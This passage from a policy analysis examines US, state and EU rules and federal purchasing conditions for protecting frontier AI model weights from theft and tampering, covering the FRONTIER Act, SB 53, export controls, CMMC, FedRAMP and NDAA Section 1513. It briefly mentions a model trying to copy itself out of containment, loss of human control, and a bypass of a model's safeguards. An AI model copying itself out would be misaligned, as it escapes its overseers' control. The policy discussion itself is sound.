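H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is the closest thing to SAFE-AI in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write and oversee the rules. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and later modifications.

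Every developer of such a model would have to report unauthorised access to its weights, or their alteration or theft, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. A "large" developer would also have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework would have to explain, among other things, how the company protects "nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". Because this covers only "nonpublic" weights, developers would not have to guard weights they have published. SAFE-AI fails to make this exception.

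The bill sets no security level. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for the frameworks. These requirements could be as strict as SL4 or so vague that each developer in effect chose its own level. An independent auditor would then check every year whether a large developer had followed its framework. A developer that promised only modest protection in its framework could pass the audit and still be easy to steal from. The very largest developers would also need a licensed private verifier to judge whether their protections were adequate.

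The verifier would judge a developer's protections adequate if, with them in place, the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore justify weaker security by showing that its model was very useful. The NRC, by contrast, is not allowed to consider cost when it decides what protection is adequate for a reactor.

A company counts as large only if, over the past three years, it both had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A well-funded company with no sales could therefore train a frontier model without publishing a security framework or hiring an auditor, although it would have to report a theft. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may take fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and only Congress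 could bring them back under the law.

Registration would give the government more information about a developer's owners than about its models. A large developer would have to file its addresses and contacts and pay a fee to cover the cost. If it is privately held, it would also have to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more. The list of owners would have some security value, because a hostile government could seek influence over a developer by investing in it.

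Each violation would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. At that rate, a single violation would have to last 285 days before the fine matched the extra security spending in the invented example. Fines for several violations at once would add up faster. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the developer to comply, a power that the HHS civil rights office has had to ask Congress for.

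LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action on the bill after 23 July, when the House referred it to two committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Containment rules could also improve protection against theft, because limits on outgoing data hinder both a thief and a model that tries to copy itself out.

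### Other federal proposals

Most of the other proposals focus on the release of models. In September 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the bill would give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, to test whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer had complained in June that the White House's voluntary review of models "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

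Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would also give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September.

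Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants NIST to write enforceable standards and independent auditors to confirm that a model meets them before its release. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists the catastrophic risks that the standards must cover, which include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but not theft of model weights.

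Anthropic wrote its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. According to the news site The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not require outside evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

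| Proposal | Who would check developers | Main penalty or power | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors and licensed verifiers, under a Commerce official | Up to $1 million per violation per day | In House committees, September 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Mandatory NSA review before release | Introduced 18 September 2026 |
| Senate draft | Still under negotiation | Power to block a release | No published text, mid-September 2026 |
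| Cantwell framework | Independent auditors, using NIST standards | No release without a passed audit | Outline of 7 October 2026, not a bill |
| Anthropic's bill | Evaluators without licences | Court order against a model | Leaked October 2026, under revision |

A check before release comes too late to prevent theft. The weights exist from the first days of training, and a developer may use a model internally for months before it sells access. A thief who takes the weights in that period gets the newest model before the public or other companies have prepared for it. SAFE-AI and the FRONTIER Act handle this better because their duties also apply to unreleased models.

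The NSA review would still help indirectly, since a model that proves good at hacking needs better protection. But giving the NSA full access could give attackers another route to the model, so the law would have to specify where the testers work and whether they may hold a copy.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). This power would help if an attacker had sabotaged a model that the developer was still running, but it would do little against theft, because a developer can't switch off a stolen copy.

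### Duties that already bind developers

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as Mills reports. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft and tampering. The FRONTIER Act borrows much of this wording.

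SB 53 requires a developer to report unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service that quietly copied a model would probably hurt nobody in the first weeks, so the developer could keep the theft secret. When a report is required, the developer normally has 15 days to make it. The FRONTIER Act removes the injury condition and shortens the deadline to 72 hours, which is its clearest improvement on state law.

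Even the federal bill would probably not have covered the April 2026 breach through Anthropic's data-labelling contractors, because the outsiders never reached the weights and nobody reported a catastrophe. SAFE-AI's broader duty to report any significant unauthorised access would have covered it. A regulator would want to know about such a breach because it exposes a weak supplier before a more serious attacker finds it.

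New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles California's law but requires reports within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as do the first disclosure duties under Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* identifies SB 315 as the first law to require annual outside audits of large AI models. Until those audits start, the public relies mainly on developers' own descriptions of their security.

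The EU's AI Act goes further on paper, requiring "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure behind them. It presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion.

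A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can satisfy the Act. Each company that signs it agrees to name the attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders and outside hackers who don't work for a state. It also agrees to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it. The code doesn't require every company to stop attacks by foreign states, so a developer could comply by planning for roughly SL3.

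These state laws have probably changed little so far. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice passed. A developer that complies may be no harder to steal from than before. Writing existing promises into law still has some value, because companies can no longer drop them when they become expensive.

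There is little direct evidence of compliance yet, and the published frameworks are hard to judge. Anthropic, for instance, redacted some of the caveats in its August 2026 risk report. The FRONTIER Act would let developers make similar redactions to protect cybersecurity, but would require them to give the Under Secretary the full version. This compromise is sensible because publishing every weakness would help attackers.

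### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's newest models under export control law. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that a particular export needs a licence. The order covered Fable 5, which Anthropic had released that week, and the more tightly restricted Mythos 5. It applied to foreign nationals in the United States and abroad. Fortune (2026) noted that this included Anthropic's own employees who were not citizens. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone.

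A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government was worried that a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards might let users find software flaws and write attack code. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

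Mills writes that on 26 June Commerce let about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, ending 18 days of restrictions. Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's announcement of the decision.

The 2026 letter appears to be the first export control on model weights to take effect against a particular developer. Mills calls it the first time the United States applied export controls directly to model weights, but in January 2025 the Biden administration issued a general rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal that May, days before companies had to comply.

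The episode concerned what users could do with a model, and nobody accused Anthropic of guarding the weights badly. But it shows how much power the government already has over developers. Officials took a leading company's best models off the market in a day, without a new law, a hearing or a published standard. They could presumably do the same to a developer with weak security, although an export licence is poorly suited to that purpose because it controls who may receive a model and does not prevent theft.

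Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). LawAI, a legal research organisation, also criticised the use of powers that were not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process.

The FRONTIER Act would create such a process. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Violating an order could cost the developer up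 to $10 million a day.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from how a developer stores a model, so the Secretary could arguably act against a company if a terrorist was about to obtain its model weights. This power would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to use export controls by citing a different threat to national security, so Congress would need to say clearly whether they could do so.

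### Large companies and thin expertise

Critics worry that regulation would entrench the leading companies. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* warns against "locking today's industry structure into law" and against unnecessary barriers for start-ups, although OpenAI would itself benefit from such barriers. A hypothetical security programme costing $10 million a year would take 0.02 percent of revenue at a company with $50 billion in annual revenue and half at one with $20 million.

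The objection is much stronger for the lower tiers of SAFE-AI than for the top one. A Tier 1 developer spends at least about $140 million on computing power for one model, so a $10 million security programme would add about 7 percent to that cost. For a company that spends $140,000 to reach Tier 2, the same programme would cost about 70 times as much as the training. A law could drop most duties for models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and lose little security, as long as the regulator could extend those duties to smaller models that tests showed to be dangerous.

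Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice said that the auditing and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan could put trade secrets at risk, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action replied that going without outside verification would be riskier. Hedger's concern is reasonable because every auditor who holds a developer's security plans becomes a target for spies. The FRONTIER Act lets developers require compliance auditors to work on their premises and doesn't forbid developers from stopping auditors taking copies away, so a careful developer could keep its most sensitive documents in its own building.

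A government regulator may also lack the skills to judge frontier AI security. Mitch and colleagues concede this, and warn that companies may treat rules as a checklist if they had no part in writing them. CFATS was short of cybersecurity experts, and a frontier AI regulator could be too, although it could borrow testers from the NSA. Fees on developers could pay for higher salaries if Congress exempted the regulator from federal pay scales.

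Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do the checking first and gradually hand it over to private firms, because no independent market for this work exists yet. Some people would leave the checking to private firms from the start, but the case for beginning with government is persuasive for the security of model weights. The NSA knows how foreign intelligence services break into networks, and few private auditors can reproduce those services' methods.

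### State laws and federal preemption

The hardest political dispute is over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own requirements on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors are targeting such laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

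Supporters want one national standard. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the bill would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that such patchworks have been costly and confusing for other digital technologies. The administration has pushed in the same direction with a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from some states.

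The three state laws so far differ little on weight security. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups all three around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer could write one security framework for all three and meet the shortest reporting deadline everywhere. A national rule would save developers more work if states began to require different security measures, for example if one demanded a type of encryption that another's rules made impractical.

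According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI has proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent state laws into federal law. This would replace the patchwork of state laws with a single national standard that is as strict as the states' existing rules. But if Congress copied California's rule on incidents unchanged, a developer could hide a theft that appears harmless from every government in the country.

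Americans for Responsible Innovation would accept preemption only if it is narrow and comes with a strong federal framework. The timing of preemption matters as much as its scope, because the FRONTIER Act would give large developers a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. If the state laws were preempted on the day of enactment, developers could have fewer security duties during that year than they have now. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.

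The bill still gives states a role in enforcement. A state attorney general could ask to receive developers' incident reports and could sue for the federal penalties, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority. State officials could therefore act if a future administration chose not to enforce the law. But they could not replace the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, so if those were weak, every state could enforce only weak rules.

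## Federal purchasing as a condition for security

The government can also set security rules as a customer. It offers a company federal business in return for meeting a standard, and withdraws the business if the company's security lapses. Officials can write such terms into purchasing rules and contracts, so they don't have to wait for Congress to pass a bill like SAFE-AI. But a developer can avoid the terms by not selling to the government.

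Federal agencies already make security a condition of their contracts to protect classified documents, military information and data in the cloud, but they have often been slow to check whether contractors comply.

### Clearance for classified work

A 1993 executive order created the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), which covers companies that handle classified information. A company can join only if a federal agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the company, its senior managers and its owners. If foreign investors have significant influence, the company must limit that influence, for example by putting cleared American directors in charge of the classified work.

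A company with a security clearance must follow detailed rules on storing, sharing and destroying secrets. If it breaks them, it can lose its clearance and the right to do classified work. People who deliberately mishandle secrets can go to prison. A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the rules were easier to follow because they were unambiguous, though other interviewees found prescriptive standards too rigid.

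The ownership checks would suit frontier AI, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have raised money from state-backed funds in the Gulf. But NISP protects classified information, and the government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that somebody produces for it. The weights of a commercial model don't meet that test, so a developer could keep its classified documents in a guarded room and its weights on an ordinary commercial network.

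### Defence contractors that checked themselves

Much sensitive military information is not classified. Engineering drawings for a weapon part may count as "controlled unclassified information", which companies keep on their own networks. A clause in the Pentagon's purchasing rules, DFARS 252.204-7012, gave contractors until the end of 2017 to protect this information by meeting the 110 security requirements in NIST standard SP 800-171. The clause also requires them to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Companies promised to comply when they signed a contract, and the Pentagon generally did not check whether they did.

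In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general to find out whether contractors were keeping that promise. For the resulting *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019), auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They excluded 17 whose contracts had expired, involved no controlled information or used only government networks. They assessed the other nine, plus one contractor from an earlier audit. They tested security controls at nine of these ten and examined only a leak of classified information at the tenth.

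All nine contractors had weaknesses. Eight had poor settings for locking out idle users or people guessing passwords. Seven did not enforce multifactor authentication, and seven allowed weak passwords. Six were slow to fix known vulnerabilities. One small contractor said multifactor authentication was a financial hardship and not standard for companies of its size, although its contract required it. Another thought multifactor authentication was unnecessary because the company controlled who entered its building.

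Nine contractors are too few to estimate a failure rate for all 12,075, and the auditors did not choose them in a way that would allow one. The audit also found that the Pentagon's contracting offices had no process for checking a company's security before awarding a contract and did not always know which contractors held controlled information. In the case of the leak, classified information stayed unprotected on a commercial cloud and a webmail server for almost two years.

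The Pentagon later required contractors to score their own security. A company starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it doesn't meet, so the lowest possible score is −203. In 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, reported a score of 104. A consultant it hired the following year calculated −142. The company paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle a federal fraud case over its security. Freshfields, a law firm, describes a steady run of such settlements that year with contractors that had accepted security terms without complying. The threat of a fraud case gives companies a reason to score themselves honestly, but a case usually comes only after a whistleblower or an investigator has found the problem.

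### Outside assessors, and a pause

In 2019 the Pentagon set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check contractors' claims about their cybersecurity. Its current version has three levels. Level 1 requires 15 basic measures and a yearly self-assessment. Level 2 requires 110 measures, and most companies at this level would need an accredited private assessor to check them every three years. Level 3 adds 24 measures against more capable attackers, and government staff check the companies.

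The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Outside assessments were due to become a condition of many contracts a year later, and the programme was to apply in full from November 2028. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that an outside Level 2 assessment would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. Those figures excluded the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because contractors should have met them already. The Pentagon expected that about 76,600 companies would eventually need an outside assessment.

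On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Officials blamed prohibitive costs and a shortage of assessors, according to *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media, 2026) puts the cost of compliance for small businesses at more than $7 billion and reports that government research had suggested the requirement would drive many businesses out of defence work. The first phase remains in force, so contractors must still meet the requirements and assess themselves (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*).

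The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Assessors asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors followed the rules, and its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said this still needed an answer. She also argued that security has to be continuous, and that an occasional check shows only where a company stands on that day. In October a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network, 2026, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*).

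Davies is right that a certificate can go out of date quickly, but the pause has left the Pentagon relying on self-assessment, with some government checks, seven years after its own auditors showed how badly self-assessment worked. Before the pause, Mitch and colleagues treated outside assessment as the remedy for those failures.

The reasons for the pause hardly apply to frontier AI. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, a $118,000 assessment would cost it less than a minute's revenue. A shortage of assessors would also matter less, because there are around ten developers to check rather than 76,600 contractors, although assessing each developer would require a much more skilled team.

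### FedRAMP and the approved cloud

Agencies that want to use a commercial cloud service are supposed to choose one with approval from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. The programme sorts services into low, moderate and high impact, according to how much damage a breach could do. The provider writes a security plan and an accredited private assessor tests it. After approval, the provider must keep scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them, or risk losing its authorisation.

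FedRAMP struggled to keep up with demand, and some agencies bypassed it. In December 2019, GAO reported that 15 of 24 large agencies had not always used FedRAMP to authorise cloud services. One agency was using 90 services without FedRAMP authorisation. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2024 GAO report as evidence that delays persisted. An AI programme could have the same problem, because an agency that wants the newest model won't want to wait a year for it to be authorised.

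In March 2025 GSA began a reform called FedRAMP 20x. It replaces much of the written documentation with automated evidence that a service is configured securely, and lets providers apply without first finding an agency to sponsor them. GSA said that year that the wait for its final review had fallen from more than a year to about five weeks. In August 2025 GSA gave priority to AI chat services for federal workers. To qualify, a service had to meet requirements such as central control of user accounts and a guarantee to keep agencies' data separate.

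These conditions are sensible for protecting agencies' data but do little to protect the model, because FedRAMP examines the cloud service an agency uses and not the company's research network. Agencies can reach models from OpenAI and Anthropic through approved clouds, and Mitch and colleagues note that this spares developers from applying the full set of federal controls where they build the models. An intruder could tamper with a model during training, and the developer could then unknowingly copy the altered weights into an approved cloud. A thief could also steal the weights from the research network without touching the approved cloud.

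### SecureAI Authorization

Mitch and colleagues designed their second approach, SecureAI Authorization, to close this gap. The White House's Office of Management and Budget would issue a memo extending secure development rules to frontier developers. The council that writes federal purchasing rules would then add a clause requiring authorisation for every AI system that agencies buy. A new FedRAMP-AI office at the General Services Administration would set the detailed requirements and accredit assessors. A board of senior technology officials from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department and other agencies would set policy and approve authorisations.

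The office would first choose one of three levels, based on how agencies would use the model and how sensitive their data is.

| Level | Data the model would handle | Security required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Personal or financial data, such as staff records | SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | National security systems data, such as law enforcement or critical transport data | SL4 |
| High | Secret and Top Secret data, such as intelligence analysis | SL5 |

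The developer would hire an accredited assessor to test its defences, and submit a security plan with supporting documents. If the office was satisfied, it would grant an authorisation for a fixed period, such as two years. During that time the developer would scan for vulnerabilities, report incidents, undergo audits and repeat the assessment after a major change to the model. A developer that found a weakness would have to write a corrective action plan. If it failed to fix the problem, the office could bar it from new federal work, warn the agencies already using its models, or revoke the authorisation.

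An assessor chosen by the developer is more likely to be lenient, as with the firms that scan merchants' systems for payment-card security, so GSA should assign the assessor itself. Repeating the assessment after every major change would be better than relying on a two-year cycle, since a developer may release several models in that time.

The levels are a bigger problem because they depend on the government's data, not on what a thief could do with the model. A developer that sold a model only for sorting staff records would fall in the low level, where the requirement could be as weak as SL1, even if the same model could help someone attack a power grid. Theft would do the same harm however the government used the model.

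The high level has the opposite fault. Developers can't yet meet it because, as Anthropic admits, they can't stop the most capable attackers. If the rule took effect now, agencies that already use frontier models for classified work would have to stop. Officials would probably grant waivers instead, and if every agency did so, the requirement would protect nothing. A requirement that rose from SL3 to SL4 and then SL5 on set dates would be more credible.

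A developer might also try to meet the high level by keeping a separate, heavily guarded copy of the model for the government. That would protect the government's data and make that copy hard to tamper with, but a thief could still steal the commercial copy, which would have nearly the same weights. The rule would do little against theft unless it covered every copy, including those that serve ordinary customers.

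SecureAI has also lost its legal starting point. Mitch and colleagues meant the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo to supplement M-22-18, a 2022 policy under which agencies collected software makers' statements that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026, OMB rescinded that policy in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), calling its processes "unproven and burdensome". Each agency now decides what assurance to ask for. OMB could still issue a separate memo on AI, but a later administration could cancel it just as easily.

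Purchasing rules can change quickly. On 1 October 2026, GSA issued an AI policy for new contracts that its staff can use immediately, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). By comparison, the FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September.

### The 2026 defence act

Congress has done more to regulate the AI that the Pentagon buys than AI developers in general. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI by LawAI's count, many of them intended to speed up adoption. The act's Section 1513 is the closest thing in federal law to a security standard for model weights.

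*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI systems the Pentagon buys and to make contractors follow it. The framework covers model weights, source code, training data and the methods used to develop a system, and it applies to companies that develop, store or host these systems under a Pentagon agreement. It must address insider threats, tampering and theft, and give priority to the most capable systems. Its strictest requirements must offer protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", the government networks that handle intelligence and military command.

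This is better designed than SecureAI in two ways. It covers the development of a model, which FedRAMP doesn't cover. It also bases the level of protection on the harm that would result if someone stole or altered the technology, so a dangerous model would need strong protection even if the Pentagon used it only for office work.

The text leaves developers some ways to avoid the requirements. A developer might sell to the Pentagon only through a cloud company and argue that it has no agreement with the department itself. The Pentagon could prevent this by making contractors pass the requirements on to their suppliers, as the DFARS clause on controlled information already does. The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development, which gives developers an argument against almost any strict measure.

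Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. It required only a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The law firm notes that CMMC began with a provision in the 2020 defence act and took years to come into effect. At the same pace, the AI framework would reach contracts in late 2031. *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, observes that whether such a law has any effect depends on work done inside the executive branch.

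The act requires the Pentagon to build the framework, as far as feasible, on existing programmes such as CMMC. That became harder when the department suspended CMMC's outside assessments, a month after the progress report was due. CMMC was already a poor fit for model weights. Its 110 basic requirements protect government information on contractors' networks, and none is a hardware limit on outgoing data like the one in SL4. The act lets the Secretary use DFARS or "other similar action", so the Pentagon could write a short set of rules for the few frontier developers without waiting for CMMC's reform.

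The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists other sections of the act that overlap with this one.

| Section | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1512 | A Pentagon security policy for the AI systems it uses, covering risks such as poisoned training data and unauthorised access |
| 1513 | Security requirements for contractors that develop, store or host AI |
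| 1532 | A ban on AI from China's DeepSeek and from companies in several hostile countries, with case-by-case waivers |
| 1533 | A common framework for assessing the models the Pentagon develops or buys, including their security |

The policy under section 1512 was due within 180 days, and a wider review was due by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The review had to cover current practices, gaps and any further powers the department needed, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The assessment framework in section 1533 is due by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). A contractor could therefore face two sets of security requirements for the same model, from two Pentagon teams on different timetables.

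In October 2026, senators from both parties proposed a bill that would also have the Pentagon create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The reports would help the department learn what its contractors do, but voluntary guidance is weaker than the binding rules that section 1513 already orders the department to write.

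### What federal business is worth to a developer

The government's leverage depends on how much a developer stands to lose. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic earned that much in about 26 hours at its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), so $200 million would be 0.4 percent of a year's sales. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI also offered their models to civilian agencies for $1 per agency for a year, presumably to gain future customers and prestige.

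Developers don't publish their total federal sales, so these contracts give only a rough idea. A simple calculation shows how large those sales would have to be. If S is a developer's federal sales, m the share of them it keeps as profit and C the extra cost of meeting the security rules over the same period, then the bargain pays when

m × S > C

Suppose C is $285 million, the extra security spending in the earlier invented example. If the developer kept 40% of its federal sales as profit, it would need more than $712 million in such sales to justify the expense, over three and a half times the maximum value of one of the Pentagon contracts.

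Federal approval can be worth more than the sales it brings directly. Banks, hospitals and defence contractors may take it as a sign that a supplier is safe, and Crowell & Moring expect the Pentagon's requirements to help set standards in the wider market. A developer may also expect its government sales to grow. If a developer secures its main set of weights to win federal work, everybody else benefits from that protection too.

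The bargain works best for modest improvements that a developer already partly wants to make, such as moving from SL2 to SL3. It works much less well for funding defences against foreign intelligence services. It also doesn't reach developers with no interest in federal customers, such as Safe Superintelligence, which isn't selling anything yet.

### The Anthropic designation

In 2026 the Pentagon used its power as a buyer against Anthropic in a dispute over how the military could use the company's model Claude, not over protecting it from theft. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Such a designation can keep a company's products out of the Pentagon and out of other contractors' work for it.

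On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

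The majority's argument could apply to almost any developer that runs and updates its own models. Some of that control helps security, since it let Anthropic quickly cut off outsiders who had obtained a key to its models in April 2026. A purchasing rule for AI security would need to distinguish between a developer that can detect and stop misuse and one that can secretly change a model in military use, which is a fair worry for a buyer.

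The dispute also tested how much federal business matters to a leading developer. Anthropic risked losing the Pentagon as a customer and did not give in, and its total revenue still grew by about 47 percent between the second and third quarters. This is imperfect evidence about security rules, because Anthropic was defending a principle and might have accepted a demand that only cost money. Even so, if the threat of losing Pentagon business did not change the company's position, it may not persuade the company to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on defences.

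Federal AI contracts are also gaining conditions other than security. A 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to an analysis published by Mondaq. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October the Pentagon issued purchasing guidance to promote "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI. A developer with excellent security could still lose its federal work over one of these conditions.

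That risk makes investment in security less attractive. If a developer thinks it has only an even chance of keeping its federal business, the sales it needs in the example double to more than $1.4 billion. OMB could reduce the risk by allowing FedRAMP to suspend an authorisation only for security failings, with a right of appeal. But an authorisation only makes a company eligible to sell. The government can normally end federal contracts for convenience, so an agency could still drop an authorised developer over an unrelated dispute.

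## Industry consortia and private certifiers for AI

The third approach that Mitch and colleagues describe, certification by an industry consortium, depends on competitive pressure to join. A developer can turn down federal business, but it may find it harder to stay out of a scheme that its competitors have joined. Two industry bodies, the Frontier Model Forum and the Coalition for Secure AI, already publish shared guidance on AI security, but neither audits, certifies or punishes anyone.

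### How FASSO would work

Mitch and colleagues call their proposed consortium the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization (FASSO). Its committees would include security experts, staff from leading developers and non-voting government officials. One committee would write and update the standards, another would decide who gets a certificate, and a third would accredit the auditors. A neutral panel would hear disputes between auditors and developers.

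A developer would register its models and submit a security self-assessment. An accredited outside auditor would then check the developer against the standards, and the certification committee would read the results and list any faults to fix. If the developer disagreed, it could appeal to the panel. The consortium would record each model's status in a public register. The developer would then have to report security incidents and major changes to the model, either of which could lead to a new audit. If it failed to fix a fault on time, the consortium could suspend its certificate and publish a summary of the violations.

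The standards would mostly prescribe specific measures, but developers whose systems don't fit the usual rule could use alternatives, much as they can under the payment card standard. Many of the standards would come from existing documents, including RAND's study of model weights.

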